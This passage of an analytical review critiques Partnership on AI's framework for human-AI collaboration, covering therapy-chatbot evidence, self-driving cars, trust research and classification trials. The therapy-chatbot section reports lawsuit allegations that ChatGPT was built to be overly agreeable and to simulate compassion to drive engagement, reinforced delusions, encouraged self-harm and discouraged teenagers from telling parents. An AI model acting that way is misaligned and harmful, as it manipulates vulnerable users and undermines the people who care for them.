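In the trial by Kuta and colleagues, the purpose-built therapy chatbot did not significantly outperform ChatGPT on any measure, though the groups were too small to rule out a modest difference. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that students with the app reported less loneliness and more positive feelings than those without it, but two of the researchers work for the company that makes the app. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten trials, eight of which used older chatbots that select from prepared responses. There is therefore more evidence for this older kind of chatbot, which is disappearing.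 The "High" benefits rating should become something like "moderate for depression, unproven for anxiety".

Choe's "N/A" on false positives and false negatives looks worst in hindsight, because a chatbot that fails to recognize a suicidal user has produced a false negative. Golden and Aboujaoude cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people a week, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They also describe a study in which widely used language models responded inappropriately to about one in five clinically sensitive prompts, while licensed therapists responded appropriately 93% of the time.

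The psychotherapist whom Choe named as the judge is usually not involved. Golden and Aboujaoude also cite a nationally representative survey from late 2025, in which 19.2% of American adolescents and young adults had asked a chatbot for mental health advice. Most of them had told nobody. For those who told nobody, the answer to question 21 is the user alone, or the company that runs the chatbot.

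On October 14, 2026, eight US states filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI under their consumer protection laws. The states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion, which encouraged people to trust it and spend more time with it, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). They also allege that it can reinforce delusions, give dangerous medical advice and sometimes encourage users to harm themselves or others. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and at times discourages them from telling their parents, according to Levy's *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (2026).

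OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children, including parental controls and break reminders, and will keep improving them. It said that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that nearly nine in ten of those who use it do so for learning, information, skills or productivity. It also said it wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry. An average is a poor measure of use by the heaviest users, who are most at risk if the allegations are true.

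ChatGPT is a general-purpose product, so the suits don't apply directly to a specialised tool like Woebot. But they challenge the assumption throughout Choe's case that trust and an empathic connection make a chatbot work. Choe wrote that users should trust a chatbot as they would a therapist sworn to confidentiality, and answered the question on trust with "Both must trust each other for the best outcome". The states describe the same warmth as a way of drawing in vulnerable people. A better answer today would include reasons for the trust, such as trial results or a reliable handover to a person in a crisis.

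### Self-driving cars since 2019

Choi's answers cover cars "during the ongoing transition" to autonomy, when a person in the car could often take over. The case uses the standard scale of driving automation, which runs from Level 0, where the person does all the driving, to Level 5, where the car never needs human attention. Tesla's Autopilot was at Level 2, so the driver had to keep watching the road. Waymo has since carried paying passengers in several American cities with nobody in the driver's seat.

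For a passenger in one of those cars, the answers on agency would change most. Choi gave the person moderate agency and the car high agency, because "humans can intervene in decision-making and action-taking". A taxi passenger can choose the destination and ask the car to stop, but can't steer around a cyclist. For the driving itself, the person's agency would drop to limited and the car's would rise to full, or close to it. Choi's note that the driver would probably be over 16 would no longer apply. The question on special needs, which Choi answered "potentially", would matter more, since a passenger who uses a wheelchair would have no driver to help them in.

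Instead of "No", the answer on frequent errors should state how many crashes of each severity the cars have per million miles, compared with human drivers on similar roads. Choi's "high" rating for the consequences of failure would stay the same, because a crash is no less dangerous to people in the car's path when the car has no driver.

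## Whether the framework was tested, used and cited

PAI offered seven completed questionnaires, each by one author, and one engineer's comment as evidence that the framework is useful. It reported no trial in which two people answered the questions about the same system, and named no product that was changed because of a team's answers. Two members of the expert group could easily have filled in the form for the same voice assistant without conferring. Comparing their answers would have shown which questions people interpret differently.

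PAI also reported no test of whether the 36 questions prompted discussion, which was its aim and so arguably a better thing to measure than agreement. It could, for example, have given the questions to half of a set of design teams, given the other half the same amount of time without them, and counted the problems each half found.

### The companion review of research on trust

The expert group did measure agreement between two people in 2019, but for a different project. Partnership on AI's *Human-AI Collaboration* (2019), which came out alongside the framework, reviews 78 articles on AI, people and trust. Knowles, Richards and Kroeger, three of its nine evaluators, later described how the group chose the articles in *The Many Facets of Trust in AI* (2022). Members put suggestions into a shared online collection and flagged any they thought didn't belong. The group dropped a text if at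 least two members had independently objected to it. Most of the remaining texts were academic, with some industry reports and a few pieces that were more journalistic. Members noticed that the collection leaned towards research on explainability (getting AI systems to give reasons for their outputs), so they added other work to balance it, including social science on what trust is.

This was a sensible way to build a reading list, but it means the review covers only what about 30 people thought relevant. A topic that looks neglected in the review may be neglected across the whole field or only in their suggestions. For example, Partnership on AI observed that many of the articles were written before the internet became ubiquitous, which may partly be because the group looked for general theories of trust.

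The review's main criticism is that most of the articles treat trust in AI as good and say little about the value of distrust. They tend to assume that explaining a system will show people that it deserves trust, and that people will then use it. Partnership on AI disputed both assumptions. Explanations sometimes make expert users more confident, but simplified accounts of how a system works have not generally been shown to help, and people often use technology they don't trust.

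PAI contrasted an AI system that helps doctors detect cancer with malware that imitates the way a victim's friends write. It thought the cancer system would be useful only if doctor and patient trust the information. The malware is a good example of where distrust helps. The cancer example is weaker because it returns to the assumption PAI was criticising. A doctor who trusts the system completely will also accept its mistakes, so the doctor needs to know which outputs to doubt.

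The review also found that trust depends on context and has several layers. Someone may trust the data behind a system but not the organisation using it, or trust a recommendation but not the platform that delivers it. The articles paid too little attention to institutional trust, which is trust in the organisations and rules behind a technology. PAI thought this might be especially important for AI, since ordinary users often can't judge a particular system and may rely instead on a general feeling about the institutions involved.

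Two of the evaluators, Knowles and Richards, developed this last point in *The Sanction of Authority* (2021). They start from a common model in which a person judges whether something is trustworthy, decides whether to accept the risk, and then acts. They argue that the public is stuck at every stage. Most people lack the expertise to assess an AI system and may not notice that they are dealing with one. They can't easily judge the risks, and they often have no way to refuse. Knowles and Richards conclude that public trust has to rest on regulation that visibly works, including documentation that outsiders can audit. They consider documentation kept within companies necessary but insufficient. A completed PAI questionnaire in a developer's files would be documentation of this internal kind.

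### What the review implies for question 23

Question 23 is whether the person and the AI system are both trusting and trustworthy. The review suggests that "yes" can be the wrong answer, although the wording makes it sound right. If a person trusts a system more than its performance justifies, a designer should want less trust. Partnership on AI proposed a better goal that Question 23 doesn't cover, which is that people should be able to work out which AI they ought to trust, and for what.

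Several of the case studies make the assumptions that the review disputes. Choi answered that a self-driving car "must be trusted for it to be used", although people do ride in vehicles that make them nervous. He had also cited a 2018 American Automobile Association survey in which about 73% of Americans distrusted such cars. Given the deaths his case describes, some of that distrust was reasonable. Zevenbergen answered that the doctor and the MRI system "should be both trusting and trustworthy", which leaves open whether they are. Nachman came closest to the review's view. She wasn't sure how to answer, because her speech system could be misused, with risks to the user and the people they talk to.

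Knowles and colleagues later worked out distinctions that could replace question 23. They sorted the literature by five questions, each with three kinds of answer, which gives up to 243 combinations. The table applies the five questions to a self-driving taxi. The passenger and pedestrian columns are illustrations and don't come from the paper.

| Question | Kinds of answer | Passenger | Pedestrian |
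|---|---|---|---|
| Who is trusting? | A user, a subject (someone the system affects) or a controller (such as a developer or regulator) | User | Subject |
| In what? | The technology, the organisation behind it, or structures such as law and oversight | The car | Traffic law and the regulator |
| On what basis? | Understanding, social relationships or feeling | Knowing when the car tends to fail | A sense that the street is normal |
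| With what aim? | To gain, maintain or restore trust | To maintain it when the car brakes oddly | To restore it after a crash nearby |
| Why does it matter? | For better decisions, for wider use, or for its own sake | Knowing when to press the stop button | Feeling safe on the street |

A single "yes" can't cover both the passenger and pedestrian columns. A display showing what the car's sensors have detected might help the passenger, but not the pedestrian, who can't see it and never agreed to the ride. The pedestrian's trust depends more on whether someone competent has approved the car and can take it off the road.

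Knowles and colleagues tested whether their categories worked elsewhere by applying them to 57 papers from a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. They needed no new categories, which is encouraging, but they sorted the papers themselves. They often had to infer a paper's position, because writers seldom say whose trust they mean. Many of the papers argued that distrust is currently the most appropriate attitude to AI, because developers have not dealt adequately with its harms.

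### How often two readers agreed

PAI sorted the 78 articles with four tags: "understanding" for what trust is, "promoting" for ways to increase it, "receiving" for the thing that people trust, and "impacting" for the effects of trust. Two members of the project group each gave every article a main tag and, where it applied, a secondary one. PAI reported that they chose the same main tag for 48% of the articles, and that agreement was 69% when secondary tags counted as well.

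The first figure is low for a choice among four options. In PAI's counts, "understanding" and "promoting" were much more common than the other two. Two people picking main tags at random in those overall proportions would have matched on roughly 31% of the articles, though this is an estimate because the published counts combine main and secondary tags. The two readers did better than chance, but not by much.

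The 69% is harder to interpret because PAI didn't explain what it counted as agreement. Two readers who each picked two of the four tags at random would share at least one about 83% of the time. So either PAI's standard was stricter than one shared tag, or many articles had only one tag, or the readers did worse than chance, which seems unlikely.

The people tagging articles had chosen to work on trust, and they had only four tags, each with a one-line definition. The framework has 36 questions and undefined scales, so two people would probably not agree more often on how much "agency" a chatbot has. But describing a product is a different task from tagging an article, and people would presumably agree almost perfectly on some of PAI's questions, such as whether the system works through a screen or by voice. Without a trial, nobody can say which questions are reliable enough for comparing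 systems.

### Classification schemes that survey respondents tried out

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) ran the kind of trial that PAI did not. It worked with the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and the US Department of Homeland Security, which both wanted a way to sort AI systems for policy. *Classifying AI Systems* (Aiken, 2021) reports that 361 Americans, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, made 1,831 classifications. Each respondent read short descriptions of three to five systems, such as a credit scorer or a missile defence system, and classified them under one of four frameworks.

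Three of the frameworks had only two characteristics, autonomy and impact, and differed mainly in how they described autonomy. The fourth had nine, including the industry, the intended user and the structure of the data. Aiken called an answer consistent if at least 65% of respondents gave it, and accurate if it also matched the answer experts settled on. The experts sometimes disagreed, so "accurate" here means close to an expert consensus.

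| Result | Finding |
|---|---|
| Best two-characteristic framework | Consistent and accurate for 44% of the characteristics that respondents rated |
| Nine-characteristic framework | Consistent for 51%, accurate for 48% |
| Impact, under the best short framework | Consistent for five of eight systems |
| Autonomy, under the same framework | Consistent for two of eight systems |
| Average respondent, all frameworks | Matched the experts 51% of the time |

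Ratings of autonomy were the weakest throughout. Under the nine-characteristic framework, respondents did not rate autonomy both consistently and accurately for any system. For Caster, which predicts harmful interactions between drugs, 76% agreed that autonomy was medium, but the experts had rated it low. The share of all pairs of respondents who gave the same answer ranged from 94% for the impact of the missile defence system to 28% for the autonomy of two other systems.

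This casts doubt on PAI's question 11. Agency, as PAI used the word, is close to what CSET called autonomy, which CSET's respondents struggled to rate even when given written definitions. PAI's scale has more steps than any of CSET's and no definitions. Developers know their systems far better than online volunteers who spent about 11 minutes on the whole survey, which probably helps with technical facts. It may not help much with a vague scale, since the respondents who said they were more familiar with AI were no more accurate. Aiken also tried the survey on 11 US government staff, too few to settle the matter. They matched the experts 58% of the time, compared with 52% for the online respondents, and reached consistent answers on 57% of the impact ratings but only 29% of the autonomy ratings.

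The trial also showed that a one-page grid summarising the levels might help. In the first round, half of the respondents could consult one while they worked. The other half matched the experts less often, only 43% of the time, and the difference was statistically significant. PAI could add such a grid with little effort.

Aiken also recommends labels that describe what a system does. The best short framework replaced "high", "medium" and "low" autonomy with three levels:

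- **Action:** the system decides and acts without a person.
- **Decision:** it recommends something, and a person has to act on it.
- **Perception:** it flags information, and a person evaluates it, decides and acts.

The evidence for the descriptive labels is weaker than the recommendation suggests, because this framework also had shorter definitions than the high-medium-low one. Another short version, with the levels "significant", "some" and "minimal", also produced more consistent autonomy ratings than the longer one. Still, the descriptive labels would have settled some of the difficulties in PAI's cases. Zevenbergen left the MRI system's agency blank, but "perception" fits it fairly well, because the doctor interprets the image and decides what to do. Nachman's speech system would be at "decision", since it suggests replies and the user picks one. Michel's drawing tool would be at "action",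 along with the self-driving car, because it draws its strokes without asking. Those two would look odd together without the rating for impact, which separates them.

Answers also varied more when a description didn't name a specific use. One system only scored the quality of face images, to help developers of facial recognition, but 64% of respondents thought it posed a risk to fundamental human rights. Aiken suspected that public debate about facial recognition had influenced them. Story's case covers tutoring systems in general, so it doesn't name a specific use either. A PAI form would be more reliable if its first line named one product and one use.

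PAI's questions cover whether people know that they are dealing with AI, whether bystanders have consented, and whether the system can convey its confidence. CSET's four frameworks cover none of these, and they leave no room for an answer like Nachman's, in which the explanation matters more than the rating. CSET kept its lists short on purpose. Aiken argued that each extra characteristic makes a framework harder to use, may require information that companies keep private, and makes systems harder to compare. Those are good reasons for a regulator with hundreds of systems to sort, but PAI's longer list better suits a team designing one product, which needs to notice what it has missed more than it needs to compare systems.

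After the trial, the OECD published an expanded version of the nine-characteristic framework for public comment in 2021, collected more than 160 further classifications, and planned to use them to revise the framework.

### Guidelines and later schemes

In 2019, the same year as PAI's report, Amershi and colleagues at Microsoft published guidelines for how AI systems should interact with people, and had designers try them on existing products. *Deconstructing Human-AI Collaboration* (Holter and El-Assady, 2024) describes the guidelines as a base from which practitioners can build systems for people to use. Guidelines are easier to test than questions such as PAI's "How human-like is the AI system?" because a designer can check whether a product complies with them. If designers can't agree on whether a product complies with a guideline, the guideline needs rewriting.

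PAI's questions are more useful earlier, when a team is still deciding which rules matter for its product. The two tools would probably work well together, though PAI did not link its questions to any set of guidelines.

Holter and El-Assady proposed a scheme with nine characteristics grouped under agency, interaction and adaptation. They drew a first version from published research and refined it through interviews with nine researchers. The scheme defines agency as control over how the work proceeds and responsibility for decisions. It classifies systems by who has agency and whether the designers fixed this in advance or the person and system negotiate it as they go. This distinction would have helped Choi, whose ratings of "moderate" for the person and "high" for the AI might apply both to a car that drives itself only on motorways and to one that offers to take over when the driver seems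 tired.

Holter and El-Assady also left out the type of user because, they reasoned, it influences a design but doesn't describe the system. PAI gave people their own part of the framework, which was right for its purpose because the same tutoring program calls for different safeguards with a six-year-old than with an adult. Holter and El-Assady tried their scheme on three systems but did the classifying themselves, so the trial doesn't show that others would classify the systems the same way.

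*Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) proposes a framework for judging how well a collaboration works, using factors such as its goals, the quality of the interaction and how the person and the system divide tasks. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology also published a taxonomy in 2024 that sorts uses of AI into 16 activities.

### Citations and use

The trust review is the part of the expert group's work that later research most clearly used. Knowles and colleagues reanalysed its 78 texts, pointed readers to PAI's published insights and bibliography, and thanked PAI for bringing them together. They don't discuss the framework's 36 questions. In the trust review, PAI found that the articles defined AI in so many ways that their results were hard to compare, and it recommended the framework for telling types of collaboration apart. This is a reasonable use, but PAI published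 both the review and the framework, in the same month.

Later work on similar problems mostly didn't use the framework. Aiken cites PAI only for its database of incidents involving AI, from which CSET had identified and classified more than 100 further systems. Holter and El-Assady's survey of research on human-AI collaboration doesn't cite PAI, and neither does the American taxonomy of 16 activities. None of these works criticises the framework.

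Searches for the framework by name, on the web and in a large archive of research papers, found PAI's own pages but no independent evaluation, named user or published criticism. The searches did not cover the OECD's catalogue of AI tools, reviews of ethics toolkits, university reading lists or PAI's later projects, any of which might mention it. PAI designed the questions for conversations within teams, so some teams may have used them and had little reason to publish the results.
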